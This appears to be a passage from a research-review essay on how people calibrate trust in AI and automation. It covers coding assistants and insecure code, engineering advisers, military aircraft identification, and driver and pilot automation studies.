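The developers were cautious about the AI's code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. This caution fits a 2025 poll, cited in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), in which more developers distrusted AI output than trusted it. But the developers in the experiment misjudged whether the tool was worth using. They could see whether the code worked, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they did not simply have a poor sense of time.

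People can also underestimate the benefit. In a trial described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers wrote a simple web server, and those with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. They estimated their own gain at about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The server was a small, self-contained exercise, whereas METR's projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers knew a great deal about them that nobody had written down for an AI to read.

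The slowdown was found among experts using early-2025 tools on familiar code. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, although either result could be due to chance. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR considers the results too unreliable to estimate the size of the gain.

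Developers may have some idea of where AI helps even if they misjudge how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Both estimates come from one blogger's reanalysis of data with the same selection problems.

In a review of studies of AI coding assistants, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig (2026) also found that positive effects were more common in developers' perceptions than in objective measurements. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), some field experiments that gave randomly chosen developers access to AI found a significant increase in the number of code changes their projects accepted, while others found no significant change. Users' own reports are therefore not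 a reliable way for a manager to find out whether a tool saves time.

### Design engineers with an AI adviser

Unlike METR's developers, who lacked feedback on what they misjudged, participants in an experiment on truss design got feedback after every decision and still misjudged the AI and themselves. A truss is a frame of straight bars, like those that support many bridges and roofs. In *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022), 100 mechanical engineering students tried to make trusses stronger for their weight. In each of 30 problems, a student chose a change, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final decision and immediately learned whether it was a good one. For half of the students, the AI was right 80% of the time in the first 20 problems and 20% of the time in the last 10. For the rest, its accuracy started at 20% and rose to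 80%.

The published scores imply that students working alone chose well only about a third of the time. They should therefore have accepted most suggestions from the good AI and been much warier of the bad one. But according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, their confidence in the AI changed only when it performed badly. They also lost confidence in themselves when the AI's accuracy changed, even if it had improved.

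Among students using the bad AI, those who were confident in themselves generally relied on it less and scored higher. Yet their confidence was mostly unrelated to how well they chose without help. Confidence may have protected them simply by making them ignore bad advice, or their good scores may have made them confident.

*Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is a related study that used chess positions. It found that people's confidence in themselves, rather than in the AI, determined whether they accepted its advice. People often blamed themselves for the AI's poor performance, lost confidence in themselves and then relied on the AI more.

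The feedback may have been too limited to prevent this. A truss designer who rejected a suggestion learned whether her own move was good, but not whether the AI's would have been better. Berger and colleagues' analysis suggested that people need feedback to learn when to overrule an AI. These results suggest that the feedback should include separate scores for the person's first choice and the AI's suggestion.

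AI advice has also had mixed effects on designs. Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, had teams design truss bridges and abruptly changed the problem partway through. The AI improved weak teams' results before the change but worsened strong teams' results throughout. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* attributes the harm to mental overload and misplaced confidence.

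Individuals designing drones did better with AI than without it, whether or not they called themselves experts. *When faced with increasing complexity* (Singh and colleagues, 2021) found that designers with AI explored more widely, while those without it put more effort into adjusting a design's details. An adviser that broadens the search may be useful even if its individual suggestions are unreliable, as long as the designer can test what she finds.

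Engineers can also trust good advice too little. In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) asked 90 people to choose the better of two jet-engine brackets. Participants could see each bracket's mass and a simulation of how it deformed under load. In one experiment, they could also see how long each bracket would take to make. They followed the AI's correct suggestions less often than they should have. Showing them a similar design that the AI would also have recommended made no detectable difference.

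The stakes in these experiments were low. A student lost five points for a bad truss, while a practising engineer who approves one could lose her licence. Fear of that might make her check more carefully, or reject good advice because she finds it easier to defend her own judgement.

### Flaws in programs that work

A program can do everything its user asks and still be insecure, so running it is a poor test of security. In an early experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

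Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let an application count a user's unread Gmail messages, with the user's permission. The developers knew the researchers would judge whether the code worked and whether it was secure.

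| Result | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Working Gmail programs | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Average time on the Gmail task | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure programs, both tasks | None | None |
| Developers who said their program was not secure, both tasks | 8 of 44 | 3 of 44 |

Copilot greatly helped developers write programs that worked, but it did not make them significantly more secure. The difference in the last row could be due to chance. All 44 encrypted connections worked, but none of the programs checked that the server's name matched the name on its security certificate. An attacker could therefore use a certificate for another site to pose as the server. The connection works without this check, so a developer who tests it sees nothing wrong.

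Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot in their own words. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the chats and asked Copilot to improve the code using security best practices. It fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, but only 42% of the missing name checks, and it missed three kinds of flaw in the Gmail programs entirely. In the checking rule, d (the chance that a check catches an error) was high for one flaw and zero for others.

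Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers build a small website with user accounts. Working programs scored an average of 1.81 out of 5 for security when written without AI, 2.07 with the free version of Google's Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version. These differences could be due to chance. Of the programs written without AI, 40% stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those written with it. But about 95% of programs in every group allowed another website to send commands in a logged-in user's name.

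Programmers with more years of experience wrote slightly more secure code, and several said they used their experience to check Gemini's suggestions. Prior security experience did not raise the scores. One developer reported trusting the code because they did not know enough to tell whether it was insecure. Such users cannot calibrate their trust by inspecting the code, because they do not know which faults to look for.

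*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) concludes from the earlier research that if nobody states a security requirement, the product's security depends on the AI's defaults. Newer models may have safer defaults than the ones in these experiments, but a developer still can't tell from a working program whether they do.

Practice finding faults might help. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a teaching platform that plants small, realistic bugs in AI-written code so that students have to review and repair it. However, planted bugs have known answers, and a student who learns to find them may still not notice that a requirement is missing from the task itself.

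### A correct calculation for the wrong load

Physical engineering has the same problem. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to write a program that checks steel floor beams. The beams are 6 metres long, 3 metres apart and supported at each end. The floor itself weighs 4 kilonewtons per square metre (kN/m²), or about 400 kilograms per square metre. The specification is for an office and allows 2.5 kN/m² for people and furniture.

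The program multiplies the floor's weight by a safety factor of 1.35 and the other load by 1.5, and then multiplies the total by the spacing between beams. The load on each metre of beam is

w = 3 × (1.35 × 4 + 1.5 × 2.5) = 27.45 kN.

The bending moment measures how strongly the load bends the beam. For a beam of length L it is greatest in the middle, where it equals

M = wL²/8 = 27.45 × 36/8 = 123.5 kilonewton metres (kNm).

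The chosen beam can resist 150 kNm, so it passes the program's check. The engineer runs her unit tests, which compare the outputs of parts of the program with known answers, and they all pass.

The program's arithmetic is correct, but the load it assumed is too low for the client's planned use of the room. The client plans to fill it with shelves of paper records, which need an allowance of 7.5 kN/m². This raises the bending moment to 224.8 kNm, about 50% more than the beam can resist. Even without the safety factors, full shelves would produce 155 kNm.

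| Error | Bending moment calculated | Do tests against the specification find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program forgets to square the length | 20.6 kNm instead of 123.5 | Yes |
| The program leaves out the spacing | 41.2 kNm instead of 123.5 | Yes |
| The specification says archive, but the AI uses the office load | 123.5 kNm instead of 224.8 | Yes, if the tester takes the load from the specification |
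| The specification says office, but the client will store records | 123.5 kNm instead of 224.8 | No |

If the AI writes both the program and the tests, it may use the office load in both, and the third error will pass the tests too. A colleague who recalculates the beam by hand from the same specification will also get 123.5 kNm in the last case, and everyone will become more confident in the wrong answer. To find the error, somebody has to ask the client what the room is for.

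Mistakes in the specification make checking less effective than it seems. In the earlier invented example, a check that cost 10 and caught 95% of errors reduced the expected cost of a structural calculation from 100 to 15. If a fifth of all errors come from the specification and the check cannot catch them, it catches only 76% of errors, and the expected cost is 34. The check is still worthwhile, but most of the remaining risk comes from specification errors, which repeating the check will not find.

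After 500 beams without a failed test, the engineer has good reason to trust the program's arithmetic, but she has learned nothing about whether the specifications were right. If the record makes her less inclined to question the specified loads, she is overtrusting the result, even though her trust in the arithmetic is well calibrated.

### When a mistake can be undone

A software company can often tolerate finding a fault after release, because it can give a new version to a few users, watch for problems and restore the old version if something breaks. If a fault would cost 10,000 over a month and the harm builds up evenly, removing it after a day limits the loss to about 333. At the same checking cost as before, the company could accept code unchecked if the code were right more than 96.8% of the time, compared with 99.895% for the structural calculation.

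Fixing software after release works only if somebody notices the fault before it does much harm. Users soon complain about a button that does nothing, but a missing certificate check may cause no visible problem until an attacker exploits it. The company can then correct the code in minutes, but it cannot recover data that the attacker has already copied. Software that controls a machine may also do physical damage before anyone can switch it off.

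A structural engineer can correct the archive load cheaply while the beam exists only on a drawing. Once the floor is in place, the owner may have to empty the room and pay for extra steel. Nandy and colleagues note that uncertainty about a design often remains until after expensive testing or use. The archive's beams might carry the first shelves without difficulty and become overloaded years later, as the client adds records.

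## Experiments with soldiers, pilots and drivers

Soldiers, pilots and drivers often have only seconds to decide whether to follow a machine, so they cannot redo its work by hand as an engineer can. Researchers study such decisions by giving people a timed task with advice, including some wrong advice, and recording how often they follow the wrong advice.

### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

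Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a soldier's task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. The experiment had five steps:

1. People learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
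2. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and immediate feedback.
3. They then identified ten more. They had 10 seconds for each of the first five, whose features were partly hidden, and 7 seconds for each of the last five, which had one feature completely hidden.
4. After each answer, a "team member" usually offered its own identification. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been through extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.
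5. People saw their first answer again and either kept it or changed it. In about one round in nine no advice came, and the first answer stood.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected the rate to depend on "AI background", a score from 0 to 1 that combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Beginners in many subjects become overconfident once they know a little, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Horowitz and Kahn therefore predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would trust it about as much as it deserves.

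The results roughly fit that pattern. In a model that holds people's other characteristics constant, those with the least AI background changed their answer after 20% of the AI's identifications. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

This curve counts every change of answer, whether the AI was right or wrong, so it measures reliance rather than mistakes. Experts who rarely change their answers may be resisting bad advice or ignoring good advice. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence on whether changing answers helped people who had done poorly during practice. Of the changes that affected accuracy, only about half were for the better among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

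The evidence that a lot of AI knowledge goes with less reliance is also much weaker than the evidence that a little goes with more. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 for AI background, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The published coefficients put the peak of the curve at about 0.42, so most people were on the rising part. They also imply that the 16% figure is for a score of about 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score anyone reached, about 0.9, the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with the least background. The raw averages do fall at the upper end.

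Many people also had little skill at identifying the aircraft themselves. They averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing gains by following any adviser that is right more than half of the time, so changing an answer is weak evidence that such a person is biased. People seem to have had some sense of their own ability, since those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after more than 25% of the AI's identifications, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

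People followed a well-tested human analyst most often, but when the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more often than the human. How well the AI had been tested made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general, so publishing test results may do little to persuade the most sceptical users. Testing mattered much more to people who were already fairly trusting of AI.

### Cadets at West Point

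In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's answer by eye.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
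|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the third row are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. If the AI was wrong in half of the rounds, as the design implies, the cadets followed about 8% of its wrong answers and the civilians about 18%. An analysis by Kahn and colleagues, limited to rounds with wrong advice, gives almost the same figures (8.3% and 18.2%). The true gap may be wider, because an AI can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets probably gave more right first answers.

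The gap may exist because the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The analysis that produced 8.3% and 18.2% adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background, and the gap remained. But five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill, since a person who guesses will get four or five of them right almost one time in five. Adjusting for this score therefore removes only part of the effect of skill, and the rest appears as an effect of being at West Point.

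In this analysis, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. This result fits poorly with Horowitz and Kahn's explanation for their curve, and with the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. The cadets did know more, with 14% answering both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original public sample.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may already have been more careful when they arrived. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. The civilians had also taken part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft has not become easier since then.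 That is true, but people's expectations of an AI adviser may have changed a great deal. An academy could separate the effect of training from that of selection by giving a randomly chosen half of its cadets a course on AI errors before the test and the other half the same course afterwards.

The experiment could not measure failures to act when a system gives no alert, because in the rounds without advice the cadets' first answer was final. They never had to decide, as an air-defence officer does when the screen shows no warning, whether the sky is really empty.

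The cadets took more notice than the civilians of how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether it was an AI or a human made no reliable difference to them. The matched civilians changed theirs at about the same rate in either case, 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the contrast is more informative than the levels.)

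Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That response would be sensible in the field, where tested systems usually are more reliable, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets had learned to respect a claim about testing, which helps only if the claim is true. An officer who receives a new system described in its manual as "extensively tested" would still need to know who tested it and on what.

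### When a right answer counts as aversion

The last row of the table probably doesn't show that cadets and civilians reject good advice equally often, because its totals seem to include every easier round with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals do not fit this. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total, and an AI gave the advice in about 44% of rounds. That comes to 519, almost exactly the 516 in the table. The civilian total also matches the number of all their easier rounds with AI advice.

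The paper counts someone as following the AI only if they change their answer. A cadet who correctly says "enemy", gets the same answer from the AI and keeps hers appears to count as rejecting correct advice. If half of the advice was right, the cadets "rejected" about 89% of the correct advice and the civilians about 90%, probably because they had already answered correctly in most of those cases.

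A rough adjustment assumes that the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice. Of the 258 or so rounds with right advice, about 59 would then have started with a wrong answer. The cadets accepted the correction in 29 of these and rejected it in about 30, or half. If the civilians' first answers were right 52% of the time, about 382 of their rounds with right advice started with a wrong answer. They accepted the correction in 78 of these and rejected it in the rest, or about 80%. On these assumptions, the cadets were much more willing than the civilians to accept a good correction.

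The result depends heavily on how accurate the first answers were under time pressure. If both groups were right 65% of the time, they would have rejected about 68% and 72% of good corrections, which is hardly a difference. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion, and they treat the equal percentages as evidence against the prediction. They also conclude that both groups reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. Neither conclusion is safe until someone counts only the rounds in which the AI and the person disagreed. The finding about wrong advice does not have this problem, because people can change to a wrong answer only if their first answer was right.

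### What senior officers want from a system

Cadets will use such systems, but more senior officers influence which ones the military adopts. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment from October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, which varied randomly in nine features. The table shows how some of these features affected trust, on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

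| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths rise from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Precision rises from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| The system becomes fully autonomous instead of sharing control with a person | −0.09 |
| International rules apply instead of none | +0.09 |
| The system collects intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| Its contribution to the mission rises from medium to high | +0.05 |

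The officers trusted systems that shared control with a person more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones. American and international rules raised trust about equally. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China, France or another country had also adopted it.

The size of each effect depends on the range of values Lushenko chose, so these numbers do not show that officers care three times as much about civilian deaths as about precision. Deaths ran from almost none to hundreds or more, while the least precise system was still moderately precise. A system that missed most of its targets would probably have lost more trust. One officer was willing to accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, which amounts to weighing L against B in the acting rule.

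Trust usually involves uncertainty about the outcome, but these descriptions told the officers how many people had died and how much the system had helped. Their answers may therefore show whether they approved of a known result more than whether they would depend on a system without knowing the result. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they do not trust, and calls this a serious problem. It is less serious if they approve a system for trials to find out whether it deserves trust.

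Most of the officers' average ratings in the later article lie between 0.58 and 0.70, slightly on the trusting side of neutral. The average fell below the midpoint, to 0.47, only at the highest level of civilian deaths. These ratings call for some caution about the claim in Lushenko's (2024) earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines.

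### Pilots and drivers who know a system's limits

Simulators let researchers make an automated system fail safely and vary what pilots and drivers know about it.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, tested a program that helps pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. Some instructor pilots knew only how reliable the program was overall, while others also saw its confidence level at each moment. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls and estimated more accurately how often the program was right. A pilot cannot judge from an overall figure whether to believe the program in a particular case, and p in the checking rule has to describe a single answer for the same reason.

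Information given before a journey can also change what drivers do during it. In *Introduction matters* (2018), Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave some drivers an introduction to an automated car that encouraged trust and gave others one that lowered it. The first group reported more trust, looked at the road less and took longer to take over when they had to avoid an obstacle. Some of them hit it, while nobody in the second group did. The first group was also more likely to overrule the car when taking over was optional, which is surprising given their greater trust. Lowering trust might still cause problems. A wary driver who takes over needlessly could cause an accident on a real road, and one who never lets the car drive gets no benefit from the automation.

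Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) found something more surprising in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*. Their simulated car drove itself through snow, and some drivers had a display showing how uncertain it was that the car could keep driving itself. These drivers said they trusted the car less than the others did, and they took over faster when necessary. They also spent more time looking away from the road.

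### Why measures of trust disagree

In questionnaires from the snow experiment, drivers with the display reported trusting the car less, although the eye-tracking data alone might have suggested that they trusted it more. Both results can be accurate, because questionnaires and eye tracking measure different things. The drivers looked away because they trusted the display to do some of the watching and to warn them.

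Factors other than trust can affect each of these measures. A driver may watch the road closely because she distrusts the car or because she has nothing else to do. She may take over quickly because she was suspicious or because she has fast reactions, and slowly because she was not paying attention or because she checked her mirrors first. Questionnaire answers given after the drive may reflect a frightening last minute more than the calm half hour before it. Switching answers in the aircraft experiment is a more direct measure of reliance, but it also depends on how sure people were of their first answer.

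Researchers have also measured trust through heart-rate variability and brain activity, in work cited by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*. These signals do not depend on what people are willing to admit, but they are hard to interpret. A driver's heart may race because she fears what the car will do next or because a lorry has pulled out.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which brain recordings and decisions gave conflicting results. Seventeen people, with an average age of 24, watched the view from a drone in poor visibility and had to say whether each object on the ground was a target. A marker over the object turned red if an AI took it for a target and blue if not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to answer by pressing a button. The AI was fast but less accurate in some blocks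 and slower but more accurate in others.

People were right about 87% of the time when the fast AI was right, and 50.2% of the time when it was wrong. With the slower AI, the figures were about 90% and 61.1%. Baker and colleagues call the response to the fast AI "blind compliance", which is stronger than the results justify. With only two possible answers, a person who followed every wrong marker would never have been right when the AI was wrong. Since people were right about half the time, they either resisted about half of the wrong markers or were guessing. The experiment also changed the AI's speed and accuracy together, so it cannot show that speed alone caused the difference.

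A program that analysed the participants' brain signals did better than the participants themselves. When the fast AI was wrong, the program picked the correct answer 70.1% of the time from signals recorded around the moment of decision. Baker and colleagues conclude that people's brains had registered what they saw before the AI's cue changed their response. If so, people can appear to rely fully on the AI when they press a button, even though part of their perception still disagrees with it. The study is a small preprint, and the program also selected which stretch of the recording to use, so other researchers would need to replicate the result before anyone connected such a program to a weapon.

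In the aircraft experiments, people had to commit to an answer before they heard the AI's. In the drone task, the AI's colour appeared over the object while people were still deciding what it was, which is closer to how a targeting screen would probably work. If early advice is harder to resist, West Point cadets would follow more than 8% of the AI's wrong identifications on such a screen. An army could test this cheaply by showing two groups the same aircraft, giving one group the AI's advice before they answer and the other group the advice afterwards. If the order mattered, the army could require operators to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, whenever they have the time.

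### Fear, fatigue, orders and an enemy

Chen and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited relevance outside them. The difference between experiments and real conditions is especially large for soldiers. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, cadets earned a small course bonus for finishing it whether or not their answers were right, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft. Lushenko likewise concedes that his survey did not reproduce lack of sleep or anxiety. It is not obvious whether fear would make people rely on AI more or less. A frightened operator might accept any advice, or might ignore a correct identification because she already expects an attack, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988.

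Short experiments also leave out the months in which a system works well. The adviser in the aircraft task was wrong about half of the time, and an army would soon stop using a system that inaccurate. Real operators are more likely to encounter an error after hundreds of correct answers. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. The cadets' low error rate may therefore understate how often real operators would make such errors, particularly at the end of a long night shift.

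The cadets had no procedure to obey and no commander waiting for an answer, but an officer may have both. If the standing procedure is to follow the system unless there is clear evidence against it, an officer who follows a wrong recommendation may be obeying an order rather than showing a bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction and suggest testing it with teams. Training individual officers would not solve the problem of obedience to a bad procedure, because the fault would lie with whoever wrote it.

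The experiments didn't include an enemy trying to deceive the operators, whereas a real enemy could wait until they relied on the system before using a decoy. Military exercises come closer to these conditions than any survey. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe the US Army's Warfighter exercises, in which command staffs fight a simulated battle against a live opponent who is free to choose tactics. Researchers could add an AI adviser to such an exercise, let the staff come to trust it over several days, and then plant a few wrong recommendations. By then the staff would be tired, under orders and facing an opponent trying to fool them, though they would still know that nobody could be killed.

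## Field records: cars, aircraft and code in daily use

Records of daily use cover months of ordinary operation, which short experiments leave out. Taxi companies and regulators count crashes, the US Air Force counts the pilots a safety system has saved, and software companies log every change to their code. But each of these records misses some failures, so a low number may mean only that nobody noticed them.

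### Cars that need a watching driver

A low crash rate with driver assistance is no evidence that the same software could drive alone, because the rate reflects how the car and driver perform together. When the system drifts towards a barrier and the driver pulls the car back, no crash is recorded. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to make that correction.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing the work oneself. Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator to watch, which is exhausting, and to step in when the automation fails. Operators no longer practise their skills every day but still need them in a rare emergency, so Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before.

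Her argument implies that a more reliable car can be more dangerous. Suppose a car needs correcting every 10 miles. Its driver stays alert and misses only one failure in 1,000, so an uncorrected failure occurs every 10,000 miles. A better version needs correcting every 1,000 miles, but its driver has stopped expecting trouble and misses one failure in five. Uncorrected failures now occur every 5,000 miles, which is twice as often, even though the car fails one-hundredth as often. A car that fails once in a million miles is safer than either, even if nobody watches it.

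These numbers are invented, and the improvement backfires only if the driver's chance of missing a failure rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Whether this happens depends on how quickly people stop paying attention. In *Do you trust me?*, drivers spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, while an experimenter in the back seat controlled it. When a hazard suddenly appeared and the car moved to avoid it, most drivers did not intervene. The researchers interpret this as trust, but they did not ask the drivers about it. The drivers may have been too startled to react. Doing nothing was also reasonable, since the car was already avoiding the hazard.

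A laboratory experiment complicates Bainbridge's argument. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, participants watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles. One version of the autopilot made 27 errors and the other made 5, but participants' minds wandered about as much with both. If drivers behave the same way, their attention drifts as soon as their only job is to watch, and making the car more reliable does not make them less alert. However, even the better autopilot failed in about 7% of trials. Nobody would use a car that failed that often, so the experiment cannot show what happens to attention after months without a failure. To find out, researchers need to film drivers' eyes over months in their own cars, because crash records do not show where drivers were looking on trips that ended safely.

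### Driverless taxis against human drivers

Driverless taxis avoid Bainbridge's problem because they have no supervising driver, and researchers can directly compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo has the longest record, but the comparisons that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes cover only a small part of Waymo's mileage.

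| Miles covered | What the researchers counted | Human drivers in the comparison | Waymo's rate was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to the police | Benchmark adjusted for vehicle type, road type and underreporting | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | The same benchmark | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | All drivers; drivers of the newest cars | 88%; 86% |
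| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | All drivers; drivers of the newest cars | 92%; 90% |

A later comparison covering 56.7 million miles divided crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The size of the advantage depends on what the researchers count. People often do not report minor crashes to the police, so the human rate includes an estimate of the missing crashes, and a different estimate would change the 55% figure. The insurance studies counted third-party liability claims, which people make against whoever they think was at fault. If another driver runs into a stationary taxi, the claim will usually go to that driver's insurer. The 88% and 92% figures therefore reflect how seldom Waymo has to pay as well as how seldom its cars crash.

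The insurance differences were statistically significant, but a percentage based on a few claims can look more precise than it is. If human drivers would have caused 25 injury claims over the same distance in which the taxis caused 2, the reduction would be 92%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 71%, which would still be a large improvement, to 99%.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses the crash reports that operators must file under a federal order. It compares the mix of crash types in driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, so it doesn't rely on any company's mileage. If intersection crashes fall by more than other crashes, they make up a smaller share of the total. Suppose 30 of every 100 human crashes happen at intersections. If driverless cars cut these to 3 and the other 70 to 21, the intersection share falls from 30% to 12.5% (3 of 24).

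The mix of crash types agrees with Waymo's figures on intersections, which makes those figures more credible. The conclusion that the cars crash less overall still depends on the mileage, because 20 intersection crashes and 140 others would also give an intersection share of 12.5%.

These comparisons give passengers in Waymo's cities good reason to trust its taxis to avoid injuries, but weaker reason to trust them in a city with heavy snow or to trust another company's taxis.

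### A safety system that watches the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) monitors the pilot's flying, whereas a driver-assistance car relies on the driver to monitor the system. If an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, Auto-GCAS takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. It can save a pilot who has become disoriented or passed out in a tight turn. The system almost never flies the aircraft, so pilots keep practising their skills and Bainbridge's main worry does not apply.

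Many pilots disliked the idea at first. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes "fierce resistance" even though the system could save lives. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some decision-makers also believed good pilots do not crash and would not need such a system.

The designers responded by ranking three requirements: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last, although it was the system's purpose. A system that took control during a low-level attack could endanger the pilot, and pilots would switch it off.

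The Auto-GCAS team used time to decide when an intervention would annoy the pilot, whereas earlier efforts had used height above the ground. Test pilots flew towards the ground under different conditions, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The team used these flights to set the system to act when 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system did not act sooner than they would have.

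In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about their trust in the system. The lack of false alarms mattered most to the pilots, who also valued the system's reliability in tests, a recovery manoeuvre like the one they had learned, and two arrows on the display that move together as the system prepares to act.

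Pilots can override the system or turn it off. Lyons and colleagues do not list this among the reasons for trust, but it may still have made pilots willing to try the system. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that a good opinion of the development team had raised their trust in the system before they flew with it. The pilots had better grounds for this trust transfer than a school usually has, because they worked with the engineers and could judge their competence.

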